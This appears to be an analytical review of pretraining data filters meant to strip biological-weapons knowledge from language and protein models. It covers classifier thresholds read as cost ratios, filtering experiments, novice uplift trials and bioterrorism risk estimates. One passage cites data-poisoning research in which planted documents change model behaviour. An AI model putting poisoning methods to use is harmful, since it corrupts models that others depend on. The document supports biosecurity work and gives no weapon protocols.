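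Some filters select data by category and need no score. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They could filter by category because a public database already labels each protein with the organism it comes from. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins along with similar proteins from other organisms. Narrower ones removed all viral proteins, only those from viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, or only those from viruses that infect humans. Choosing among these categories resembles choosing a threshold. A developer who removes all viral proteins also loses those of viruses that infect only bacteria, and must judge the extra protection worth that loss. Category filters can still miss a dangerous protein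 if it falls outside the chosen category or carries the wrong label.

### The thresholds as cost ratios

The table uses each text filter's threshold as stated. For the two F1 thresholds, it uses the formula R = 2 / F1 − 1.

| Filter | Threshold | Share removed | Cost of a miss : cost of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, keyword list and classifier | 0.0105 | 4.96% of annealing documents | 94 : 1 |
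| Same filter, weaker variant | 0.5 | 2.02% of annealing documents, 0.94% of pretraining documents | 1 : 1 |
| Weapons, small fine-tuned classifier | 0.939 | Not given in the text | 1 : 15 |
| Medicine, whole documents | Best F1 (0.941) | Varies with the corpus | 1.1 : 1 |
| Medicine, single tokens | Best F1 (0.894) | Varies with the corpus | 1.2 : 1 |
| Medicine, data budget | Top 20% of tokens | 20% of tokens | Unknown |

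The first and third rows differ by a factor of more than 1,400, although both teams wanted to remove weapons-related knowledge without harming the rest of the model. A score of 0.939 from Chen and colleagues' classifier probably doesn't mean a probability of 93.9%. If it did, their threshold would mean that they would rather leave 15 weapons documents in the corpus than lose one harmless document, a view that nobody who builds such a filter is likely to hold.

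The data budget has no entry because the share removed doesn't determine the ratio, which depends on how likely the last document removed was to be medical. If that probability was 5%, the budget implies a ratio of 19 to 1, and if it was 50%, 1 to 1. A fixed budget also implies different ratios for different corpora. In the invented corpus, moving from point A to point B loses about 53 harmless documents for each miss prevented. If hazardous documents were ten times rarer, the same two thresholds would remove nearly the same number of documents, but the move would lose about 533 harmless ones for each miss prevented. A developer who reuses a 5% or 20% budget on another corpus may therefore change the cost ratio tenfold without noticing.

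Using the keyword list alone implies a higher cost ratio than the threshold of 0.0105 does, because the list removes every document it flags, including those the classifier would score below 0.0105. If the scores were calibrated, removing those low-scoring documents would make sense only at a ratio above 94 to 1.

### Why the ratios can't be taken literally

The largest problem is that the training set differs from the documents that the classifier later scores. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier scores only documents that the keyword list has flagged. If 5% of those belong to the target class, compared with 34% of the training set, the correction for a changed base rate multiplies the odds by a factor k of about 0.10. A score of 0.0105 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.11%, and the implied ratio rises from 94 to about 925. If the share is 11.4%, as the researchers' own web labels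 suggest, the ratio is about 380.

Even this correction may go too far. It assumes that the classifier learned a single base rate of 34%, but only 11% of the nearly 60,000 flagged web pages in the training set were in the target class. A classifier that can distinguish web pages from research papers could learn the lower rate for web pages. Consistent with this, at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier removed about 11% of the flagged pretraining documents, almost exactly the share that Llama labelled as in the target class. If the scores were badly inflated, it should have removed more. The match doesn't prove calibration, because false positives and misses could cancel out, and it doesn't test scores near 0.01. For web pages, any value between 94 and 925 therefore seems possible.

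The ratio for Chen and colleagues' threshold changes even more. Their classifier scored every document in the corpus, where weapons text must be rare, without a keyword list to raise the base rate first. They don't say what share of its training examples was harmful. If the share was half, and 0.1% of the corpus was hazardous as in the invented example, a score of 0.939 would correspond to a probability of about 1.5%. The implied ratio would then be 65 to 1 instead of 1 to 15. At a base rate of 0.01% it would be about 650 to 1. These base rates are guesses, but a threshold of 0.939 could be as cautious as one of 0.0105, so we can't tell from the raw thresholds which team cared more about misses.

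The F1 ratios are more reliable in one respect. Rathi and Radford chose their threshold by measuring F1 on held-out labelled data, so the classifier's scores only need to rise with the probability that text is medical. It doesn't matter that half the tokens used to train the classifier were medical. The held-out data must still have the same share of medical text as the corpus, and its labels must be right. For the token filter, the ratio compares a missed token with a lost one. It is a poor guide to the ratio for documents, because losing one harmless word usually does far less damage than losing the whole page.

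O'Brien and colleagues' filter removes a document if any chunk exceeds the threshold, so it is more likely to remove a harmless document if the document is long. Suppose each chunk of a harmless text had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. The filter would then remove 1% of harmless one-chunk texts and almost 10% of harmless ten-chunk texts. The pretraining documents average about 1,200 tokens and the classifier can read 8,192 at once, so most of them probably fit in one chunk. The extra losses fall on books and full-length papers, which also contain the most text.

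Labelling documents would give a better estimate than reading thresholds. For example, the keyword list alone removes about 30.7 million more documents from the pretraining corpus than the variant with a threshold of 0.5. If the variant catches 80% of the target documents that the list flags, using the list alone removes about 38 more harmless documents for each additional target document. If the variant catches 95%, the figure is about 155. A developer could tell these cases apart by labelling 1,000 of the documents on which the two filters disagree, because about 26 would belong to the target class in the first case and about 6 in the second. Llama had already labelled 75,000 pages, so this would be a small amount of work by comparison.

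### What developers disclose

The developers of the largest models have published less about their filters than these research teams. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed statements by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that they filter pretraining data for harmful content. None gave precise details of what the developer removed, how much it removed or how it checked the result. The post by Chen and colleagues includes a threshold and F1 scores, but it describes an experiment rather than the filter behind a released model.

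The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives both kinds of error rate for the model's refusals but neither for its safety filtering. Beam is an open-weight model that Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The section on safety filtering is one paragraph long and gives no threshold, error rate or share of data removed. In the refusal results, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. In the terms used for filters, that is a recall of 88.9% and a false positive rate of 18.5%. The report also describes how these two rates traded off against each other during training.

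Developers can disclose a filter more easily when it excludes data by category. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and that the developers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. Outsiders can debate whether the Evo 2 rule is too broad or too narrow without seeing a classifier. To judge a text filter, they would need the share of documents removed and labelled samples from both sides of the threshold. A developer might reasonably keep the hazardous documents and the keyword list private, since either could lead an attacker to dangerous material, but publishing error rates and removal shares carries much less of that risk.

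## What does moving the threshold do to the trained model?

A missed document matters only if the trained model learns something dangerous from it, and a lost document matters only if the model is worse without it. These effects are not necessarily proportional to the number of documents. A model might learn most of a subject from the first few papers it sees, or nothing new from a paper that repeats a textbook. Several teams have studied these effects by training models from scratch on data filtered with varying strictness, then testing each model on the target subject and on other subjects.

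### A threshold sweep on weapons text

Chen and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the benchmark that also supplied the labelled papers for O'Brien and colleagues' filter. Filtering at the 0.939 threshold lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Random guessing scores 25%, so the score above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

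The effect is clear but small in absolute terms. If a model answers some questions reliably and guesses at random on the rest, a score of 33.7% means it answers about 12% reliably, and 30.8% means about 8%. The unfiltered model could therefore answer few questions reliably to begin with, and the filtered model could still answer about two thirds as many. The team describes the model as medium-sized but does not give its size.

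Among the harmless subjects, chemistry and biology scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive, as expected if most lost documents come from fields close to the hazardous topic. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge hardly changed. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, which suggests noise.

The team also compared three versions of the filter across a range of thresholds. Adding a list of dangerous names to the fine-tuned classifier did not consistently improve results. The two-step version with the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier, which had raised the weapons score, gave a worse trade-off than the fine-tuned classifier alone. One possible explanation is the mismatch between synthetic and real documents. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples.

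Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found in experiments with medical text that classifiers with a higher F1 made more effective filters. They tested their classifiers on real web documents from their pretraining collection, which probably explains the difference.

### Strict and loose filters for biology text

O'Brien and colleagues compared a strict filter, which used only the keyword list, with a loose one that added the classifier at its threshold of 0.0105. Either filter could be applied to the 500 billion tokens of general pretraining and either to the annealing data, giving four combinations. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model for each combination and another on unfiltered data.

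Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, which is higher than either of Chen and colleagues' scores on questions from the same benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues therefore began by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions in a "cloze" format, where the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. Guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

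The proxy average in the table combines these two tests, so lower is better. The general average combines MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, with tests of physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Proxy, multiple choice | Proxy, cloze | Proxy average | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
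| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Strict | Loose | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Loose | Loose | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Loose | Strict | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

All four combinations removed most of the proxy knowledge that the tests can detect. Without a filter, the proxy average was 14.7 points above chance. Loose filtering throughout cut this to 5.5 points and strict filtering throughout to 4.9, so the loose filter achieved 94% of the strict filter's reduction. At face value, moving from loose to strict filtering lowers the proxy average by 0.60 points and the general average by 1.84. That move would be worthwhile only if a point of proxy knowledge mattered about three times as much as a point of general ability.

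Those small differences don't support such a precise exchange rate. With 868 and 1,076 questions, chance alone moves each proxy score by a point or more, and the two proxy tests rank the four combinations differently. Most of the 1.84-point gap in general ability comes from the reading test, where the loose model scored 51.81% and the strict model 47.29%. But the unfiltered model scored 47.08%, lower than all four filtered models. Removing virology papers is unlikely to make a model better at predicting the last word of a story, so differences between training runs, or the text that replaced the removed documents, are more plausible causes of these score differences.

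The comparison may also understate the effect of stricter filtering, because the cloze scores of all the filtered models are within two points of chance and could hardly fall further. Multiple-choice scores had room to fall, since they remained about ten points above chance, but strict and loose filtering throughout gave almost equal scores there too.

The experiment is also limited because both filters miss the same documents at the first stage. A hazardous forum post with fewer than two listed terms stays in the corpus whichever filter the developer uses. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a classifier that returns some flagged documents to the corpus. It can't show what would happen if the developer caught the documents missed at the first stage. The returned documents seem to have taught the models little of what the tests cover.

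The general average is a weak measure of the lost documents' value. If each MMLU subject counted equally, virology, medical genetics and the two biology subjects would make up less than 2% of the general average. MMLU fell by 1.7 points under strict filtering throughout. If that drop came entirely from those four subjects, their average score would have fallen by about 24 points. O'Brien and colleagues also tested high-school and college biology separately, and describe the effects of filtering on their general tests as minor. However, the biology in those tests differs greatly from the content of the immunology and virology papers that the filter removes.

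The scores give a developer little reason to prefer one of these two filters over the other. Either filter lowered the proxy average by about nine points, while the choice between them changed it by about one point at most. A developer who is unsure of the cost ratio R can therefore guess wrong within that range with little effect on the measured result. The choice then depends on things the tests didn't measure, such as how much specialists would miss the extra documents and whether a few of those documents contain something dangerous that no question covers. The comparison leaves out the variant with a threshold of 0.5, so it doesn't show how far the developer could loosen the filter before proxy knowledge returned.

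### Stricter filtering by subject

Two teams made their filters stricter by widening the category they removed. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and treated biology as the subject to filter out. Their weak filter removed the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labels as biology, about 3.7% of all tokens. Their strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because these often contain some biology.

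A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so a higher loss means less knowledge. The penalty is based on how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss as the filtered one. A penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model would reach that loss with only 5% of the full training computation. A negative penalty means that the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

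| | Biology (target) | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The strict filter gained one percentage point on the target, but the model lost most of what it would have learned about the neighbouring subjects. General subjects improved under both filters because each model trained for the same number of steps, so other articles replaced the removed ones. The strict filter's trade-off is much worse than the comparison of biology filters suggests, possibly because Shilov and colleagues tested the neighbouring subjects directly. A broad average like the one O'Brien and colleagues used could have missed most of the damage.

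Stricter filtering seemed to do much less harm to the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues, which learn by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences. The team trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on nested versions of the data. The narrowest filter, for viruses that infect humans, removed 0.11% of all entries, and the broadest, for all viral proteins and their close relatives, removed 4.8%.

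At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats and the broadest raised it by 0.161. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect. It changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.006 nats, so on these measurements the extra strictness had almost no downside.

The broad filter's measured loss of harmless knowledge is low partly because the team counted worse performance on any virus as a success, including viruses that infect only bacteria. The loss would look larger if the test of harmless knowledge included those viruses.

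The effect of filtering also varied widely between virus families, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular family. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss among the families with enough test sequences. The unfiltered models had performed best on retroviruses, so performance there had the most room to worsen. A separate test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations, by predicted effect on a protein, correlated with laboratory results. Filtering lowered that correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

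At 650 million parameters, filtering affected the virus families that the team had removed but had little effect on the others. This supports using narrow filters if the developer knows every dangerous family.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

When a document mixes hazardous and harmless text, a developer who filters whole documents must either lose the harmless text or keep the hazardous text. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

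One study compared token filters with document filters by training models with 521 million parameters at a series of thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. It measured loss on medical papers, the target for removal, and on biology papers, the neighbouring subject to be preserved. For any given rise in medical loss, biology loss rose less with the token filter than with the document filter. Filtering tokens therefore works like having a better classifier, since it can reduce both missed hazardous text and lost useful data at once.

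The gap between the two methods grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the medical loss of the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match that of the model trained with document filtering. These numbers somewhat overstate the practical difference, because a model that has never learned to produce medical words will predict medical papers badly even if it understands some of the subject. Rathi and Radford note that measuring by loss favours one of their token methods, which switches off training on those words.

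For that reason they also tested their largest models on two sets of medical exam questions, and the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering lowered some medical scores more than document filtering did. The two methods gave equivalent results on the subjects to be preserved, although token filtering slightly reduced biology scores compared with no filter. The difference was clearer when the models had to write answers to common health questions, where document filtering lowered accuracy less than token filtering did. The token-filtered models' answers were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's according to the paper's main text, or as little as a twentieth as often according to a figure caption.

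Token filtering also made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who relies on refusals as a second safeguard therefore has another reason to prefer token filtering.

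The advantage is less certain to carry over to weapons. Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, so a classifier can find the medical words in a page. But a laboratory protocol may be dangerous because of the order of its steps, even if each word is harmless alone. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem. Their classifier looks for tokens about the target subject, so it may miss tokens that contribute a lot to the dangerous ability but don't look related to it.

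### How much does a missed document teach?

Two experiments suggest that the first misses do the most harm, whereas the decision rule treats every missed document as equally harmful. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels from their best token classifier, so that some medical tokens stayed in training and some harmless ones dropped out. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping 5% of its labels would raise that to about 15%. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further errors made less difference when it was already high.

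Shilov and colleagues varied only the share of unwanted documents that the filter missed. They trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, tried to keep the models from learning Spanish, and left a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through.

If hazardous knowledge behaves like this, raising recall from 98% to 99% does more good than raising it from 50% to 51%. The cost ratio would then depend on how good the filter already is. A developer with a very accurate filter should give a high weight to each remaining miss, while one whose filter misses half the hazardous documents might gain little from catching a few more. This could also help explain why O'Brien and colleagues' strict and loose filters performed so similarly. If the models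 had already learned what they could from the documents that the shared keyword list missed, removing more of the flagged documents would add little.

But a language may be a misleading analogy for hazardous knowledge. Any few hundred Spanish stories teach much the same common words and grammar, so a model learns far more from the first ones than from the rest. Weapons knowledge probably contains more separate facts, and a paper about one pathogen may teach little about another. The protein results suggest this too, since the models needed data from a virus family to become good at that family. If so, a missed document might teach only its own contents, and the harm would depend more on which documents the filter missed than on how many.

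Shilov and colleagues also tested selective gradient masking, a way to reduce the harm from each miss. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the target subject. Text labelled as hazardous updates only that part. When training on text confidently labelled as harmless, the developer switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. All other text updates the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of what the model learned about the target subject.

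The method helps with misses because unlabelled hazardous text also tends to change the reserved part of the model. That part already handles the subject, so it takes most of the update. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, and the finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained with 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. For the 64-million-parameter model, this fraction stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. With ordinary filtering it is always 100%, because the model learns from missed text in the normal way.

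Masking also has drawbacks. On Wikipedia, its biology penalty was 99%, higher than either filter's, and its penalty for neighbouring subjects was 38%, between the weak filter's 7% and the strict filter's 67%. On general subjects, masking wasted about 5% of the training computation, whereas both filters had brought a small gain. A harmless document wrongly labelled as hazardous is still mostly lost, since the developer deletes the parameters that learned from it. If masking reduces the harm from each missed document but not from each lost one, R falls and the best threshold rises, so the developer could label fewer doubtful documents as hazardous.

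### Can a weak classifier make up for its errors by removing more?

Rathi and Radford advise developers with a poor classifier to lower the threshold and train a larger model. They reason that a larger model needs fewer examples to learn each thing, so it can still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. This works only if the filter removes a larger share of the hazardous text than of the harmless text.

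In their experiments, stricter thresholds moved the models closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, given enough scale. But at a given size, stricter thresholds also made the models worse on every subject, and the largest model in this test had only 521 million parameters. The experiment used their best token classifier at aggressive thresholds. A poor classifier would discard more harmless text to reach the same recall, so the results support their argument only indirectly.

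This strategy makes sense only for a developer with spare computation and spare data. Most of the experiments described here had enough of both. Chen and colleagues could draw on a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues let their filtered models repeat a little of the remaining text. Such experiments measure the harm of losing a certain kind of text while the total amount stays constant. A developer who had already used all the good text available would also have less text to train on, so an aggressive filter could do much more harm to the model.

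### Larger models and the text that slips through

Filtering had more effect on larger models in both studies that trained a range of model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion. The Maiwald paper also cites a 2026 paper by Roland and colleagues that reports the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

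These results compare filtered models with unfiltered models of the same size, and the gap between them can grow while both improve. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. Filtering became more effective as measured by the gap, but the largest filtered model was better at the target task than the smallest filtered model. The gap doesn't measure what a particular model can do, which someone assessing its danger needs to know.

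Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse at larger sizes, because a sufficiently capable model might work out a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues have the same worry and cite research on data poisoning, where attackers plant malicious documents in the training data. That research found that the number of documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. Attackers design those documents to have an effect, so the finding may not apply to ordinary hazardous documents, such as a stray virology paper. If it does, a larger model would need a more accurate filter for the same protection.

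The number of missed documents also grows with the size of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens, while the developer of the open-weight model Beam used 23.8 trillion, about 43 times as many. With the same base rate, recall and average document length, Beam's corpus would contain about 43 times as many missed documents. Many would repeat one another, but a larger collection is also more likely to include the rare document that explains a difficult step.

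None of these experiments measured whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The closest proxies were multiple-choice questions, which test recall of facts but not the ability to plan an experiment or work out why one failed. The other experiments used medicine, Spanish, Wikipedia biology and viral proteins as stand-ins. Biology made up nearly 4% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, and Shilov and colleagues think that truly hazardous text is probably rarer. The filters also matched their tests unusually well. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list was based on papers from the same project that produced their test questions, and Wikipedia's topic labels defined both the removed articles and the test articles. A filter aimed at real weapons knowledge would have no such guarantee of removing the text that matters.

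Repeated training runs would help clarify some of the smaller differences. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once because of the expense, and they had no 3-billion-parameter model for their two narrowest filters. The effect of filtering on viral proteins was also still growing when training ended at 150,000 steps, so longer training might have widened the gaps. More importantly, they point out that nobody can convert a change in loss or in a test score into a change in biological risk. Without that conversion, a developer who sees that a stricter filter lowered a score by half a point cannot tell whether the improvement was worth losing a million documents.

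## How can a missed hazardous document be weighed against lost harmless data?

To say whether a slightly lower test score is worth a million documents, a developer has to estimate the two costs in the ratio R. The cost of a miss comes out of a chain with four links:

The expected harm from missing a hazardous document, C(miss), is the knowledge the document adds multiplied by the extra chance of success that knowledge gives an attacker, the number of attackers, and the harm of a successful attack.

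The links are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in any one of them makes R wrong by a factor of ten. The first link is already weak because the training experiments compared whole filtered corpora, which gives at best an average over thousands of documents. They also tested only proxy knowledge.

### Does a model's help make an attack more likely to succeed?

Researchers can test the second link by giving some people a language model and others only the internet. The difference between the two groups' performance is called uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes such a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Novices had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from genetic material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial with no laboratory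 work, in which 57 novices answered biology questions or did programming tasks.

Novices with a language model were roughly four times as accurate on the computer tasks as those without one, but there was no such gain in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the group with models completed the whole laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. With 153 participants, that is about four people compared with five. Because so few succeeded, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect is wide, from a drop of nine percentage points to a rise of six.

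One explanation for the novices' failures is that laboratory work takes practical skill that no text supplies. But *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, reports that SecureBio and RAND, two organisations that study biological risk, later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice. A missed document changes little if novices fail because they lack practice, but if they fail because the model misinforms them, the documents worth removing are those that would have corrected it.

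The UK's AI Security Institute found a larger effect on planning. Non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Someone who can write a feasible protocol may still be unable to carry it out.

These trials compared access to a model with no access. A developer choosing a threshold needs to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, or two models filtered with different strictness, and none of the trials did that. The uplift they measured is the most that a filter could have taken away from those participants, and a real filter would take away less.

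### How many people would try, and how much harm would they do?

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the rest of the chain for one threat, a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The baseline estimate is that about 89,000 people in the world could make such a virus without being stopped. If AI helped with planning an attack and also raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, the estimate would rise to 981,000 people.

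That is eleven times as many people, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Each attack has about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which works out to roughly one attack every 130 years at baseline and one every 20 years with AI. The central estimate is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Overall, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion.

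These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a factor of about 250. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median was 8,000 deaths a year, compared with Righetti's 14,000. The assumed rise of ten percentage points also looks high, since the laboratory trial's results are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than six. But the trial tested models from mid-2025 on a different group of people, and Righetti was describing a possible future system.

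A larger survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, found a similar increase in risk. In it, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025. Participants who misjudged the speed of progress that badly may also have misjudged its effect on the risk, in either direction.

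The number of attackers has the least evidence behind it. Righetti estimates that 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates would try an attack in a given year, a judgement informed by a few historical cases. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim thinks the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. But the number is above zero. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, and cites University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants who used several chatbots, partly to design explosives. Anthropic has also blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons, according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting.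 The blocked attempts don't show how many of these people could have succeeded.

### What if the attacker could find the text anyway?

Most pretraining text comes from the public internet, so an attacker may be able to read a missed document without a model. C(miss) should include only the harm that the model adds. If there is a 90% chance that the attacker would have found and understood the information anyway, C(miss) falls to a tenth of its original value.

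*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) would make this discount very large, because it concludes that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still argue similarly that alarming answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

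Others argue that finding information is itself a large part of the work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. A search engine also helps only people who know what to search for, whereas SFist reports that a chatbot the microbiologist David Relman tested for its developer answered questions he hadn't thought to ask.

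The discount should therefore vary between documents. It should be close to total for a fact that appears in every virology textbook. It should be small for an obscure thesis or a page that has since disappeared from the web, because the model may be the only practical way to get the information. Filtering a model also prevents little harm if an attacker can download an unfiltered one of similar ability.

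The comparison is also harder when an assistant can search the web, because a filter removes a document from training but leaves it online, where the assistant can fetch it. Filtering such an assistant's training data helps mainly by withholding knowledge that is hard to find online or that the model needs to understand what it finds.

### What does a lost document cost?

A developer with good text to spare loses almost nothing by replacing the harmless documents a filter removes. When the replacement text is worse, the developer can train for longer. If filtering leaves a model as good on general text as an unfiltered one trained with 99% of the computation, about 1% more training should close the gap. Longer training works much less well for specific subjects. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter reduced their model's effective computation on medicine, chemistry and the environment by 67%.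 Making that up would take about three times the computation even in principle, and the model still couldn't learn a fact that appeared only in the removed articles.

Losing harmless data also harms people who needed the knowledge in it. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times that the same information underlies a biological weapon and an antidote or vaccine. According to SFist, Brian Hie of Stanford used a biological model called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, and newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer, though they could also create new toxins.

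Some of this research protects against the same attacks that a hazard filter is meant to prevent. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new British AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop anyone building a biological weapon. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. These sums show that defensive research has considerable value, but not how much of it depends on any particular text.

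The same research also protects against natural diseases. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses expert forecasts of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. The experts expected the annual risk from engineered pathogens to rise by 0.17 percentage points after 2030, nearly doubling, and the risk from natural ones to rise by 0.07 points, or 50%. These increases imply similar starting risks, a little under 0.2% for engineered pathogens and about 0.14% for natural ones. If a filter weakened attackers and vaccine researchers equally, the harm from natural pandemics could cancel much of the benefit. But vaccine researchers have colleagues, libraries and specialised tools, so they probably depend less on a general model than a lone novice does.

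### A ratio from invented figures

Suppose that 1% of Righetti's $100 billion a year depends on the 100,000 hazardous documents in the invented corpus, and that the model is in use for one year. An average miss then costs $10,000. Suppose too that the training run costs $100 million, and that losing 1% of the harmless text means training 1% longer. The 999,000 documents lost at point B then cost $1 million, or about $1 each. R is therefore 10,000, and point C is the best of the three.

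If the hazardous documents account for only 0.01% of the harm, R falls to 100 and point B is best. R is also 100 if they account for 1% but the average lost document is worth $100, perhaps because many are medical papers. With both changes, R is 1 and the developer shouldn't filter at all. I have no evidence that rules out any of these guesses.

The weighting also depends on whose losses are counted. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) warns that after a pandemic traced to a language model, courts might hold its developer liable for more than any company is worth. A company can't pay more than it has, so a developer that counts only its own losses will give too little weight to a missed hazardous document. It will also give too little weight to lost harmless data, since most of the benefit of a new vaccine that the data could have helped develop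 would go to people outside the company.

### Why neither cost stays constant

The calculation above spreads each total evenly over the documents, but losing each additional harmless document usually does more damage than losing the one before. When the first immunology paper is removed, many others cover the same material, but after a deep cut the next one may be the only source left. Suppose a model's knowledge of biology grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, so that each doubling adds the same amount. In a corpus with two million harmless biology documents, losing one more does twice as much damage as losing the first once half are gone, and 20 times as much when 100,000 remain. A shortage of good data has a similar effect, because the developer must replace a lost document with a worse one or a repeat.

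Each missed document may also do more harm after filtering, as the experiment with Spanish stories suggested. If knowledge of the hazardous subject also grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, each miss at point B adds 20 times as much knowledge as one in the unfiltered corpus, because only 5,000 of the 100,000 hazardous documents are left. If point B also removes half of the harmless biology, R is ten times as high there as before filtering. But if every hazardous document contains a separate fact, the harm per miss stays the same and R falls to half its original value. A developer would need to know how much the hazardous documents overlap to tell whether R rises or falls.

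How much a higher recall helps also depends on overlap. Suppose an attacker needs a particular piece of information, and the filter misses each source of it independently. The table shows the chance that at least one source stays in the training data.

| Sources in the corpus | Point A | Point B | Point C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 63% |
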